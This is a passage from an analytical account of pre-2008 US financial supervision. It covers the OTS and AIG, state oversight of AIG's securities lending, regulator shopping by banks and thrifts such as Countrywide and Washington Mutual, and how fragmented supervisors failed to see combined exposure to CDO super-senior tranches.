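Polakoff gave these limits much less weight. When the Federal Reserve's vice chairman, Donald Kohn, told the U.S. Senate that nobody had been responsible for the whole of AIG, Polakoff interrupted to say that the OTS should "raise their hand" and accept some responsibility. He agreed it would be wrong to call the swaps unit unregulated. Asked whether the regulatory structure or a lack of resources had stopped the OTS from recognizing the danger, he said neither had. The agency had concentrated on whether the insured debts would default and had not properly considered the collateral AIG would owe if their prices fell. He said it should have identified that risk in 2004 and insisted on a plan to reduce it.

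He also claimed "absolute authority", but his next words show he meant authority to work with other regulators in assessing risk. In his prepared statement, he said the OTS could have "requested" a smaller swap portfolio, which is weaker than an order. Two weeks later, he went further, saying the agency should have directed AIG to stop selling the swaps before December 2005.

The Congressional Oversight Panel is also inconsistent on this point. It concludes that the OTS had the power and the duty to make AIG curtail its risk, but a page later, citing OTS staff, it says the swaps were outside the agency's authority. It also doubts that the OTS, or even a better system, would have prevented the build-up of risk.

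The legal limits probably mattered less than Finn suggests, because the OTS never tested them. It rated the risk as low in July 2007, so it saw no reason to order AIG to change anything. The OTS had the authority to examine the swaps properly but didn't use it. It is much less certain that it had the authority to make AIG stop selling them. Neither the OTS nor any other supervisor of AIG had the authority to address the harm that AIG's failure could do to other firms, since preventing that harm was not part of any supervisor's job.

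### What the states knew about securities lending

State insurance departments cannot make the same defence about the lending programme, because they had power over the insurers that owned both the bonds and the mortgage securities.

While reviewing AIG's capital reports in mid-2006, New York's department learned that AIG was putting the cash into mortgage securities. It did not object, because the securities had AAA ratings and seemed easy to sell. Texas, the lead state for life insurance, discovered the purchases in mid-2007 during an examination that had begun the previous December. It raised the purchases with AIG in October. In November it told the other regulators at the supervisory college that the programme had unrealized losses of $1 billion. It then spoke privately to the OTS, which did not follow up with Texas.

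The OTS also failed to use its authority. Its staff told the Congressional Oversight Panel that, as far as they knew, the agency never used its power to look further into a part of AIG that another regulator supervised. It did not need that power in this case, because the Texas regulator had volunteered the information.

Accounts differ on how quickly the states acted. Dinallo told the U.S. Senate that New York had led an effort from early 2007 that cut the programme by 25 percent and got the parent company to guarantee $5 billion of losses. Peirce found no written record of an order to wind it down that year, and AIG's chief risk officer did not recall the regulators playing a part. By Peirce's figures, the programme grew from $70 billion in August 2007 to $94 billion in October, because AIG was lending more bonds to raise cash.

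The Congressional Oversight Panel reports a fall from $76 billion at the peak to $58 billion in September 2008, presumably on a narrower measure. That is close to Dinallo's 25 percent, but most of it probably came after the autumn of 2007. So the reduction was real, but it probably started later than he said. In February 2008 Texas and AIG were discussing a wind-down over one to two years, to avoid selling the securities at a loss. That August the states asked AIG to brief them on the parent's cash at their next quarterly meeting, but the run came before that meeting.

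### Whether the failure lay inside the regulated insurers

Hester Peirce, then a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, argues that the securities-lending losses are missing from the usual account of AIG's collapse, in which an unregulated swaps unit ruined a sound insurance group and the remedy is more regulation. The lending losses arose inside life insurers, which are among the most closely regulated firms in finance. The risk built up over years as AIG raised the share of cash collateral that its lending managers could put into asset-backed securities, from 50 percent in 1999 to 66 percent in 2003 and 75 percent in December 2005. Peirce concludes that AIG needed better risk management rather than another regulator, and that the government should have let it fail.

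State regulators believed that the swaps unit caused the run. Dinallo supported this view by saying that New York had looked at 25 other insurers with lending programmes and found no comparable trouble. In testimony quoted in Consumer Watchdog's *OTS admits fault in AIG oversight*, he argued that state law had walled off AIG's insurers from the parent's other businesses, and that taxpayers might get their money back because of the insurers' value. He put the lending losses at about $17 billion, less than 5 percent of the life insurers' assets.

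That percentage makes the losses look smaller than they were. An insurer owes most of its assets to policyholders, so its losses are better compared with its capital. By Dinallo's figures, the AIG life insurers under New York's supervision began 2008 with $1.7 billion of capital and lost $1.8 billion during the year. They would have had no capital left without a $700 million contribution, presumably from a parent company that was surviving on government loans.

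Dinallo also conceded that before 2007 the states had not monitored the lending as well as they should have. He later blamed the shared pool, which made several states "all somewhat responsible for it". New York's insurers accounted for only about 8 percent of the pool. Authority was divided, but that does not explain why New York raised no objection in 2006 to the share it did supervise. It was satisfied with the AAA ratings and did not use its power to object.

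Peirce is therefore right about where the lending losses arose, but her case against another regulator is weaker. AIG's existing group supervisor failed, but a supervisor that compared the swaps unit's retreat from subprime mortgages with the lending programme's purchases could have asked why they differed. The Federal Insurance Office, a Treasury body created after the crisis, took the lending losses as a reason to supervise such groups as a whole. Peirce's alternative of letting AIG fail would have punished its managers and owners, but it would also have left the banks that relied on its swaps with losses that no supervisor had measured.

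## How banks and thrifts chose their regulator

AIG came under the OTS through a thrift that made up a tiny part of the group. A charter mattered more to a large mortgage lender, because it determined which agency examined the lender and collected its fees, and which state lending laws it could ignore. A lender that disliked its regulator could apply for a different charter and carry on with much the same business. This form of regulatory arbitrage is called regulator shopping.

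### Changing a charter

A national bank that wanted to become a thrift applied to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). Any deposit-taking institution could convert directly if the OTS approved, according to *Conversion of Bank or Credit Union to a Federal Charter* (2001), a section of the agency's applications handbook. Commercial banks that switch charters usually need approval from the agency they want to join but not from the one they are leaving, according to *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014). So the agency that judged the application stood to gain the applicant's fees.

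Regulators were expected to turn away unsound applicants, and they had a common scale for judging them. Examiners give every bank a CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5, named after the six things they assess: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A bank rated 1 or 2 counts as sound. A bank rated 3 or worse faces more examinations, often higher fees, and pressure or orders to change its conduct. In 2009 the agencies jointly stated that a new regulator should consult the others before accepting a poorly rated bank, and that a bank should keep its existing rating when it converts.

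Colonial Bank, a state-chartered bank in Alabama, used this freedom three times. It joined the Federal Reserve System in 1997, became a national bank in 2003, and returned to a state charter outside the system in 2008. The OCC had rated Colonial 2 in 2007 but was preparing to downgrade it when it left, and believed the bank left for that reason. Colonial failed in 2009.

For Countrywide Financial, the largest American mortgage lender, a change of charter in 2007 had these effects:

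| | National bank charter | Federal thrift charter |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor of Countrywide's bank | OCC | OTS |
| Supervisor of the parent company | Federal Reserve | OTS |
| Insurer of deposits | FDIC | FDIC |
| Capital rule for the whole group | Federal Reserve's ratios | No fixed ratio |
| State lending laws | Mostly displaced, with a court case pending over subsidiaries | Displaced, on firmer legal ground |

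A thrift had to keep most of its assets in home loans and related lending, so a thrift charter was of little use to a bank that lent mainly to companies. Countrywide could easily meet the requirement.

### Why agencies wanted large firms

Like the OTS, the OCC lived on fees from the firms it supervised, and most state banking departments charged fees too. The fees rose with a bank's assets, though less than in proportion. The 2012 schedules that Rezende reproduces give these annual charges for two small banks:

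| Bank's assets | OCC | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $30,900 | $20,300 | $13,100 |
| $100 million | $49,300 | $28,600 | $37,700 |

State charters were generally cheaper, partly because the Federal Reserve or the FDIC shared the work of examining state banks and charged them nothing for it. Several states advertised the saving.

Such fees are a minor expense for a very large bank, but losing them can matter a great deal to an agency. *Switching primary federal regulators* (Rosen 2005) gives two examples involving one bank. When Chase Manhattan took a state charter after its merger with Chemical Bank in 1995, the OCC lost fees worth 2 percent of its budget. When Chase's successor returned to a national charter in 2004, New York's banking department lost 27 percent of its revenue. An agency that loses a bank no longer has to examine it, but still has to find work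 for the examiners or let them go.

The OTS had good reason to worry about losing institutions to other regulators in 2006. Citigroup had decided to move $174 billion of assets from two thrifts into its national bank, and Capital One was moving most of its retail banking the same way, according to American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006). Countrywide's bank, with $88.9 billion of assets, would replace about half of what Citigroup was moving and become the agency's fourth-largest thrift.

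### Countrywide's move to the OTS

Countrywide announced the plan in November 2006, after what it called several months of strategic analysis. It said it would grow better with "a single primary regulator as opposed to the current dual-regulator structure", and that the OTS's focus on housing suited its business. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Group Withdraws Opposition to Charter Switch for Countrywide* (2007) reported that the Greenlining Institute, a Californian advocacy group, dropped its initial opposition to the application in January. The OTS approved the conversion in early March 2007, and Countrywide's bank began operating as a thrift on March 12.

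The stated reason was incomplete but true, since two agencies had supervised Countrywide and now one would. Mark Morgan, an analyst at Rochdale Securities, saw no other motive. In Los Angeles Business Journal's *Countrywide to Become Thrift Bank*, he called regulators "a cost of doing business" and did not expect the change to affect how Countrywide operated.

American Banker reported that the OTS was widely expected to apply federal guidelines on alternative mortgages less strictly than the other agencies would. The four federal banking and thrift agencies had issued the guidelines jointly on September 29, 2006, six weeks before the announcement. Alternative mortgages include loans that let the borrower postpone repaying principal or even pay less than the interest due. A thrift executive told the paper that the OTS was "a little more relaxed" because it understood these products and left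 more to the on-site examiner's judgement.

The prospect of looser capital rules also made the thrift charter attractive. In the Los Angeles Times article *Countrywide seeks to become savings bank* (2006), the analyst Mark Agah said that thrifts would face much looser capital requirements than banks under the new international rules then being negotiated. HousingWire later reported that under the Federal Reserve and the OCC, Countrywide had to record a loss as soon as it eased a borrower's terms, whereas the OTS would let it avoid the charge if it could show that the collateral was still strong. Countrywide eased the terms of about 2,000 loans in June 2007, roughly double its monthly number a year earlier.

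The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission gave the most specific account of Countrywide's motive. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) cites the Commission's finding that Countrywide switched regulators because the OCC was looking harder at its property appraisals and the Federal Reserve had criticized option ARMs, which are adjustable-rate mortgages that let borrowers choose how much to pay each month. If that is right, the company's explanation and its critics' explanation are nearly the same, because replacing two regulators with one also removed both regulators' objections.

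Countrywide's move to the OTS cannot explain the loans that ruined it, because it made most of them while the Federal Reserve and the OCC still supervised it. The subprime market was already failing when the conversion took effect, and Countrywide spent less than 16 months under the OTS before Bank of America bought it on July 1, 2008. The case is still good evidence that a lender could escape unwelcome scrutiny by changing regulators.

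### How federal charters displaced state lending laws

American Banker's sources also mentioned pre-emption, the principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Suppose a state bans prepayment penalties (fees for paying off a loan early) on expensive mortgages. A mortgage company with only a state licence has to drop the penalty. But a federal thrift can keep charging it if federal rules override the ban, and the borrower may not know which kind of lender is making the offer.

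The OTS claimed especially broad power to override state lending laws. In its 1996 rules, it declared that federal regulation alone governed lending by federal thrifts, except for general state laws, such as those on contracts and property, that affected lending only incidentally. In 2003 both the OTS and the OCC declared that Georgia's new law against predatory lending did not bind the lenders they chartered. In January 2004 the OCC adopted rules for national banks that were similar to the OTS's but somewhat narrower.

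The two agencies' positions differed most over operating subsidiaries, the separate companies through which many national banks made mortgages. Michigan wanted to license and examine one owned by Wachovia, and the Supreme Court was due to hear the case on November 29, 2006, less than three weeks after Countrywide's announcement. A partner in a Washington law firm told American Banker that the thrift charter would "get a boon" if the OCC lost. The OCC won in April 2007, so this advantage of a thrift charter largely disappeared a month after Countrywide acquired one.

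A reasonable argument for pre-emption is that a nationwide lender would otherwise have to follow 50 sets of lending rules, and borrowers would bear some of the cost. But this argument assumes that a federal rule replaces the state rule. Much subprime lending had no such federal rule until July 2008, when the Federal Reserve issued broad standards for high-cost mortgages. Before then, a federal charter could free a lender from a state's restrictions without putting it under equivalent federal ones.

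Pre-emption probably contributed less to the crisis than this suggests. Most of the largest subprime lenders were non-banks, and pre-emption did not shield those independent of any federally chartered bank from state law. It mattered more because it gave lenders a reason to seek a federal charter and brought revenue to the agencies that granted one. A state that passed a strict lending law risked driving its banks to the OCC or the OTS.

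### Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual, based in Seattle, never had to switch regulators because it was already the OTS's largest thrift. It had about $300 billion of assets when it failed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history. The inspectors general of the Treasury and the FDIC jointly investigated and reported in 2010 that its fees supplied 12 to 15 percent of the OTS's revenue from 2003 to 2008.

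The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in 2011 that OTS examiners had recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual from 2004 to 2008, in its lending, risk management and asset quality. The examiners asked for corrections and the managers promised them, but at the next examination the examiners found many of the same faults. The OTS nevertheless rated the thrift 2, meaning sound, until February 2008. It took no enforcement action over the thrift's lending or soundness until that year, and then relied on informal measures, a board resolution in March and a memorandum of understanding in September.

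The FDIC, which insured the deposits, had backup authority but struggled to use it. Under a 2002 agreement between the agencies, it could join the examination of a thrift with a good rating only if it showed that the thrift posed a heightened risk to the insurance fund. This requirement was circular, because the FDIC needed to see the loans to show the risk, and the OTS sometimes refused to let FDIC examiners review loan files. In the summer of 2008, the FDIC wanted to lower the thrift's rating to 4, while the OTS wanted to keep it at 3. The OTS agreed to a 4 on September 18, a week before it closed the thrift.

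The FDIC sold Washington Mutual to JPMorgan Chase the same day. Agarwal and colleagues note that without such a deal, the failure would have exhausted the deposit insurance fund. They cite the case as the clearest example of how inconsistent oversight can delay corrective action.

The fees are consistent with the OTS protecting its income, but they do not prove that it did. An agency intent on pleasing its largest payer would be unlikely to record 500 faults. However, recorded faults did Washington Mutual little harm if no penalty followed, so examiners could report them honestly without putting the fees at risk. The OTS also had an innocent, though bad, reason for patience, because the thrift was profitable while house prices rose and its loan losses were still low. The OTS clearly had authority that it did not use, but how far the fees explain this is harder to say because officials seldom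 record such a motive.

The OTS did a more active favour for IndyMac, a Californian thrift that failed in July 2008. That May, an OTS regional director let IndyMac count $18 million it had just received from its parent company as if the money had arrived before March 31. This allowed the thrift to report that it was "well capitalized" at the end of the quarter, so it did not need the FDIC's permission to keep taking deposits through brokers. The $18 million was too little to save a thrift with about $30 billion of assets, but backdating it delayed a public warning that the capital rules would otherwise have required.

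### Whether banks got better ratings by switching

Investigators chose these few extreme cases because the firms failed. Rezende looked for a general pattern in examinations of commercial banks from 1993 to 2012. Among national banks with a rating of 3, about one-third of those that kept their charter received a better rating at the next examination, compared with about two-thirds of those that moved to a state charter. State banks showed a similar pattern, with about one-third of those that kept their charter receiving a better rating, compared with half of those that became national banks.

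That comparison could mislead, because if regulators accept only the healthier applicants, banks that switch will do better even under fair examiners. Rezende therefore needed a reason for switching that was unrelated to a bank's health, and he used the fees. In New York in 2012, a bank with $50 million of assets paid about $13,100, and a bank just over that size paid about $36,700. Crossing such a threshold gives a bank a reason to consider another charter without changing the quality of its loans. To exclude the effect of ratings, he calculated the fee each bank would have paid if banks differed only in size.

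The results were large in both directions:

| | Chance of a rating of 3 or worse if the bank stays | If it switches, simple estimate | If it switches, estimate using fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a national to a state charter | 12% | 5% | Almost zero |
| From a state to a national charter | 13–14% | 4% | Almost zero |

Banks that switched regulators gained in both directions, which suggests that each regulator treated newcomers better than similar banks it already supervised. If one agency were simply more lenient, banks moving to it would have gained and banks leaving it would have lost.

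There is some reason to doubt the "almost zero" result. Rezende acknowledges that the estimate barely changed when he swapped one set of fees for another, and that most of the difference between the last two columns comes from the mathematical form of the model. He also had to apply states' 2013 fee schedules to earlier years. The sample includes only banks with $20 million to $500 million in assets and no thrifts, so it cannot show how the OTS treated a lender of Countrywide's size.

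Banks that had recently switched regulators also failed more often than other banks with the same rating, as would be expected if their new regulators had rated them too generously. Among banks rated 1 at the end of 2006, those that had switched in the previous four years were about three times as likely to fail by 2012. Among banks rated 2, they were about 50 percent more likely to fail. In a broader model that held ratings and other characteristics constant, a bank that had recently switched had a 0.74 percent chance of failing in a given year, against 0.27 percent for one that had not. Rezende does not claim that switching caused the failures, only that ratings understated risk more at banks that had recently switched.

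Changing charter gained Silverton Bank and Vineyard Bank time, whether or not the new regulator meant to favour them. Silverton moved from a state to a national charter in August 2007 with a rating of 2, although OCC examiners had found significant weaknesses that May. The OCC completed its first full examination in June 2008, 17 months after the bank's last one, although the limit was 12 months. It lowered the rating to 5. In Vineyard's case, an OCC official said the agency had not known about steps that the previous regulators had taken over the bank's problems.

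### Whether some regulators were easier than others

Agarwal and colleagues avoided the problem of choice by studying banks whose examiners changed on a schedule the banks did not choose. After a 1994 law, state and federal examiners took turns rating state-chartered banks in good condition, alternating every 12 or 18 months. Both kinds of examiner therefore rated the same bank, in an order that did not depend on its health.

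From 1996 to 2010, the same bank's rating tended to worsen after a federal examination and recover after a state one. Federal examiners issued 62 percent of all downgrades and 69 percent of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners issued 55 percent of the upgrades, reversing some of the federal downgrades.

Because a harsher rating is not necessarily more accurate, Agarwal and colleagues offer further evidence for their view that the states were too lenient. Banks that federal examiners had rated much more harshly than state examiners had were more likely to fall into severe distress later. States with a wider gap between federal and state ratings had more bank failures. The gap also widened by about half when a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, which suggests that state officials went easier on banks when local jobs were at risk. They concede that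 these are correlations, and a state with a weak economy could have both anxious officials and failing banks. They found no sign that federal strictness reduced lending, at least in the short run.

Esther George of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City objected, in American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, that state and federal examiners are in continuing dialogue, and that the schedule mainly determines who signs the report and who talks to the banker. If so, the agencies might be leaving it to federal examiners to deliver bad news that both had agreed on. But Agarwal and colleagues also found that when the rotation began and federal examiners stopped coming every year, ratings became more generous than those of similar national banks and thrifts. That is difficult to explain if state and federal examiners were acting together.

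The federal examiners in the study came from the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, which charged these banks nothing for examinations, so the result does not show that federal agencies in general were strict. The state departments did charge, and they were even more lenient with larger banks, which paid more. Fees might explain this, though larger banks also employ more people and are harder to understand. The OTS funded itself through fees, as the state departments did.

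### Moving loans to a mortgage subsidiary

A banking group could get lighter oversight of some of its lending without changing its charter by making the loans through a mortgage company it owned. In *Mortgage Companies and Regulatory Arbitrage*, Demyanyk and Loutskina (2012) compared lending by banks and by mortgage companies within the same groups, so that differences between groups would not distort the result.

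Suppose a bank makes mortgages worth half its total assets each year, intending to sell them, and holds each one for 90 days. At any moment it has unsold mortgages worth 12.5 percent of its assets. These require capital equal to 1 percent of its assets at the full 8 percent capital charge, or 0.5 percent at the half charge for sound first mortgages. A group could save this capital by lending through a mortgage company and keeping its stake in the company below 80 percent, because the company's loans then didn't count toward the group's capital requirement. Demyanyk and Loutskina found that groups short of capital were more likely to set up a mortgage company or to lend more through one they already had.

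They then examined about 1.4 million loans from 2005 and 2006. The mortgage companies' borrowers had lower credit scores and lower incomes, and borrowed more relative to their incomes. They were also 5 percent (apparently percentage points) more likely to fall behind or default within two years, compared with an average rate of 9 percent across the sample. When the market for such loans closed in 2007, mortgage losses rose more at groups whose banks had been making more loans for sale, but not at groups whose mortgage companies had been making more.

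The comparison assumes that the bank could have made all the same loans if the rules had been equal. But a group might have sent its weaker applicants to the mortgage company simply because that company specialized in them, in which case the total amount of bad lending might have been much the same under equal rules. Demyanyk and Loutskina tested several such explanations and still found lower standards at the mortgage companies. Their study gives stronger evidence of where groups put their risky loans than of how many they would otherwise have declined.

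They go too far in attributing the gap largely to the Act of 1999, which they say left these companies with no regulator of their own and the group supervisor with only limited, advisory powers. The Act's limits on examination did not cover ordinary mortgage subsidiaries. The Federal Reserve could have examined them, but in 1998 it had adopted a formal policy of not routinely examining such companies for compliance with consumer law. The groups chose the route with lighter supervision, and supervision stayed light because the Federal Reserve did not use its authority.

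### The case for competition among regulators

Defenders of the system argue that a single regulator would also have the wrong incentives. Congress and the public blame an agency when banks fail but rarely credit it for allowing a useful product, so a monopoly regulator has good reason to refuse new ones. Individual examiners may also prefer what Rosen (2003) calls a "quiet life", with simple portfolios to review and little risk to their careers. A bank with a sound but unfamiliar plan therefore needs another regulator to turn to, and Rosen found evidence in *Is Three a Crowd?* that banks switched regulators to escape such examiners.

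Choice also allows agencies to specialize. A lender that makes only mortgages may be better off with examiners who see mortgages every day, as Countrywide argued. Since the crisis, small banks that changed charters have mostly moved from national to state ones, according to the Richmond Fed's *Shopping for Bank Regulators*. In it, the banking law scholar Arthur Wilmarth explains that a state regulator is more likely to answer their phone calls. Some banks switched for narrower reasons. Chase Manhattan changed the regulator of its Delaware bank in 1990 so that it could sell insurance. HSBC's American bank changed its charter in 2004 to expand more easily across the country.

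The evidence on switching is also more mixed than the stories of failed banks suggest. Rosen counted 2,298 changes of main federal regulator between 1977 and 2003. About one bank in nine switched at least once, and a third of the changes followed mergers, which often force a choice between two regulators. He excluded those and compared the other switchers with similar banks that had stayed. From the year before a switch to five years after, annual profit rose by 0.09 percentage points of assets, about a tenth of the usual level. Capital fell by 0.46 points of assets, about a twentieth, but profit relative to its volatility did not worsen. Rosen concluded that the evidence was consistent with useful competition between regulators and not with a race to the bottom.

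Even the OTS's losses in 2006 fit his view better than the simplest version of a race, in which the laxest agency always wins. Citigroup and Capital One were moving their thrifts' assets into national banks just as Countrywide was preparing to give up its national bank charter.

Rezende's findings are the most direct evidence against this case. If competition only matched banks to suitable regulators, banks that switched would not end up with ratings that understated their risk. Rezende also points out that in Rosen's data, banks that switched after 1991 failed more often, although Rosen did not think the switch was the cause. Rosen's study period ended in 2003, before house prices fell. A bank that takes on more risk usually reports higher profits until the losses arrive, as Citigroup did with its liquidity puts, so five good years after a switch are not much reassurance. Rosen also studied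 only switches among the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, not switches to the OTS.

An agency that fears losing banks may go easier on all of them, including those that never apply to leave. Comparisons of banks that switched regulators with banks that stayed cannot measure this effect, because leniency toward the stayers narrows the gap between the two groups and makes switching look more harmless. Washington Mutual may have benefited from such leniency, though nobody has shown that it ever threatened to leave.

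The theory behind regulatory competition comes from the economist Charles Tiebout's model of towns, in which people move to the town whose services and taxes suit them. Rosen notes that the model gives the best result only when moving costs nothing and no one's choice harms outsiders. Competition can work reasonably well for burdens that fall on the bank itself, such as duplicate paperwork or an unreturned phone call, but it works badly for the risk of failure, because the bank's owners keep the profits from lighter supervision while the insurance fund, other banks and borrowers bear much of the loss.

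Congress accepted part of this reasoning in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which abolished the OTS and made it harder for troubled banks to switch charters. But sound banks can still choose between a national regulator and a state one.

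## Why no agency could see or act on the whole

Even an agency that had no fear of losing its banks could examine only the firms it supervised. By the summer of 2007, several of the world's largest financial firms had all bet that the super-senior tranches of mortgage CDOs would almost never lose money. These firms had different supervisors, and nobody had added up their combined exposure.

### One bet under many supervisors

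| Firm | Exposure in 2007 | What the figure measures | Main supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | $43 billion | Super-senior tranches on September 30, after hedges | Federal Reserve for the group, OCC for Citibank, SEC for the securities firm |
| Merrill Lynch | $32 billion | All positions in CDOs of asset-backed securities on June 29, after hedges | SEC, by the firm's consent |
| UBS | $50 billion | Super-senior tranches just before the crisis | Swiss Federal Banking Commission |
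| AIG | $78 billion | Multi-sector CDOs insured through swaps, at the end of the year | OTS |
| Five bond insurers | $69 billion | American CDOs of asset-backed securities that they guaranteed | State insurance departments |

The Citigroup figure comes from the bank's press release *Citi's Sub-Prime Related Exposure in Securities and Banking* (2007) and includes $25 billion that stems from Citibank's liquidity puts. Merrill Lynch (2007) reported its figure with its third-quarter results. The UBS figure comes from *Subprime Crisis* (2008), an inquiry into the bank's losses by its supervisor, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission.

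Bond insurers guarantee that bondholders will receive their interest and principal. They are also called monolines because state law confines them to this one kind of insurance. According to Euromoney's *Structured finance market round up*, Ambac had guaranteed $29.2 billion of these CDOs, MBIA $19.3 billion, XLCA $16.1 billion, CIFG $4 billion and FSA less than $400 million. These figures omit FGIC, one of the four largest bond insurers. *Monolines in a world of pain*, a Risk.net article, gives a higher figure for MBIA of $30.6 billion in December 2007, probably because it uses a broader measure.

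The rows add up to about $272 billion, but this total is rough because some of the firms insured others. For example, Citigroup reported $53.4 billion of super-senior holdings before hedges and $42.9 billion after them. Other firms, often bond insurers, carried the risk on the remaining $10.5 billion, so adding the larger figure to the insurers' row would count it twice. The UBS figure appears to be before hedges. If AIG and the bond insurers had covered all of UBS's holdings, the true total would be nearer $220 billion. To calculate the true total, an agency had to know how much each firm held and which firm had insured which tranche.

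A 10 percent fall in the value of all these tranches would have cost about $27 billion. The OTS, which supervised the largest single exposure, would have seen less than $8 billion of that. The actual losses were much larger. UBS alone wrote down about $21.7 billion on its super-senior investments.

The bet also moved between firms, and therefore between supervisors. Merrill Lynch had insured many of its CDOs with AIG. When AIG pulled back in 2006, Merrill turned to the bond insurers and then began keeping more tranches uninsured, according to *The Madness*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report. New risk that would once have gone to AIG, supervised by the OTS, went first to bond insurers, supervised by state insurance departments, and then stayed with Merrill, supervised by the SEC. The OTS could have accurately recorded AIG's withdrawal as a reduction in AIG's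 risk.

Merrill's exposure fell from $32.1 billion to $15.2 billion over three months in the summer of 2007. Write-downs accounted for $6.9 billion of the fall. The other $10 billion or so must have come mainly from sales or new hedges. A hedge with a bond insurer lowers the exposure that the SEC sees and raises the exposure that a state insurance department sees.

### What each supervisor had

| Supervisor | What it had | What it lacked |
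|---|---|---|
| OCC | Examiners inside Citibank all year, who criticized risk management in the CDO business | Direct knowledge of the affiliates that assembled the CDOs |
| Federal Reserve | Examiners at Citigroup, and other supervisors' findings | Enough staff on its Citigroup team |
| SEC | Merrill's filings and regular meetings; an examination of Citigroup's securities firm every three years | The positions of the insurers behind both firms' hedges |
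| Swiss Federal Banking Commission | UBS's own risk figures | UBS's true exposure, which the bank itself did not know |
| OTS | AIG's figure of $25.2 billion for swaps with subprime exposure | A reliable total |
| State insurance departments | The bond insurers' guarantees of swaps that their subsidiaries sold | Authority over the swaps themselves |

The guarantees in the last row need explaining because state regulators generally did not let bond insurers sell credit default swaps. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond Insurers* (2008), they did let each insurer set up a subsidiary to sell the swaps and then insure the subsidiary. That policy brought the risk back to the regulated company, so the states could have counted it. The industry they oversaw guaranteed $2.3 trillion of bonds and collected $3.2 billion in premiums in 2006.

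An agency that asked the banks for their total subprime exposure in early 2007 would have got an inaccurate answer. The Swiss commission asked UBS about subprime mortgages that March. According to *Die Behörden unter dem Druck der Finanzkrise und der Herausgabe von UBS-Kundendaten* (Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen, 2010), an inquiry by the Swiss parliament's oversight committees, UBS misjudged its own exposure and even hoped to profit from a collapse of the market.

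UBS had the positions on its books, but its reports to senior managers left out any position it regarded as hedged. Some of these hedges covered only the first 2 to 4 percent of losses. Suppose UBS owned a $1 billion tranche with protection against the first 4 percent of losses. The report to senior managers would show no exposure. If the tranche then lost 20 percent of its value, the protection would pay $40 million and UBS would lose the other $160 million.

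Managers at the American firms were not much better informed. At Citigroup, one division could assemble a CDO, another could buy protection on the assets in it, and a third could take on its super-senior tranche. Regulators noted in November 2007 that the size of the exposure had surprised many of the group's senior managers and directors. HousingWire, citing the crisis commission's documents, reported that Merrill had $30.4 billion of mortgage-related securities it did not disclose to investors, and that the amount "startled" its chief executive, Stanley O'Neal.

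Capital reports would not have revealed the bet either. International rules let a bank use its own models of price movements to set the capital it held against trading assets, and the recorded prices of super-senior tranches hardly moved. Citigroup therefore judged that the synthetic tranches it held for trading, which were built from credit default swaps instead of mortgage securities, needed effectively no capital. UBS's positions needed little. The two banks' combined capital requirement for these tranches would have been close to zero.

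The official statistics on derivatives also missed large losses outside American banks. OCC figures put American banks' losses from defaulting derivatives counterparties at only $2.7 billion from 2007 to early 2011. ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, found that the swaps carrying subprime risk were held not by American banks but by their non-bank affiliates, international banks, and firms that were not banks when they took the losses. Just two American non-banks had losses related to bond insurers of as much as $21 billion, nearly eight times the OCC's total.

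A combined view would have been most useful for assessing the bond insurers. UBS relied mainly on its internal ratings to decide whether an insurer could pay. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission faulted UBS for ignoring that an insurer becomes more likely to fail as the CDOs it has guaranteed lose value. To judge UBS's hedge, someone had to know what the same insurer had guaranteed for everybody else. The insurer's state regulator could find that out, but it had no duty to UBS.

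### What the agencies could share

Legal secrecy explains less of this than one might expect. The law kept examination findings mainly from the public, and an agency could usually share them with another agency that promised to keep them secret. The 1999 Act expressly allowed the Federal Reserve and state insurance regulators to exchange confidential information about groups they both supervised. In 2007, Texas's insurance regulator told the OTS about AIG's securities lending, and neither agency recorded any legal difficulty.

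The law mostly permitted agencies to share information but seldom required them to. No agency had a duty to collect positions across banks, securities firms and insurers, or the power to demand them from all three. Agencies had to negotiate many sharing arrangements one by one. The SEC and the Federal Reserve signed a general agreement to share information about the investment banks only in July 2008, almost four months after Bear Stearns collapsed.

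But supervisors could move faster when they wanted to. On March 6, 2008, the Senior Supervisors Group, made up of supervisors from several countries, published a joint assessment of what had gone wrong at large banks and securities firms. They needed no new law to compare firms this way and could have done it in 2006.

In Switzerland, one commission supervised both big banks, UBS and Credit Suisse, as whole groups. Yet the Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen found that the commission's UBS and Credit Suisse teams shared clearly too little information with each other. This suggests that merging American agencies would not by itself have produced the missing total. The commission's successor, FINMA (2009), conceded that with hindsight the commission had been weak both in spotting risks early and in acting on them.

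### The President's Working Group and the umbrella supervisor

The United States had a body for discussing risks that crossed agency lines. President Reagan created the President's Working Group on Financial Markets by executive order in March 1988, after the October 1987 stock market crash. The Treasury secretary chaired it, and the other members were the heads of the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC. They could study a problem, report to the president and recommend laws. Agencies had to give the group information to the extent existing law allowed.

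The order gave the group no power to make rules, examine a firm or overrule a member. The Treasury supplied its administrative support. The OCC, the OTS and the state insurance departments were not members, though the group could consult others. The members' agencies were the main group-level supervisors of Citigroup and Merrill Lynch, which had $75 billion of the $272 billion in the table.

However, the group could have great influence when all four members agreed. In November 1999 it recommended that Congress exclude most privately negotiated swaps from the CFTC's authority, and the Act of 2000 largely did so. The group's most consequential advice helped keep an agency from collecting the kind of data needed in this example.

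The Federal Reserve's role as umbrella supervisor was no substitute, because an umbrella supervisor oversees one corporate group at a time. The Fed had full responsibility for only one row of the table, Citigroup's $43 billion, and some authority over UBS's American operations. It could assess whether Citigroup was sound but had no mandate to compare Citigroup with AIG or Ambac.

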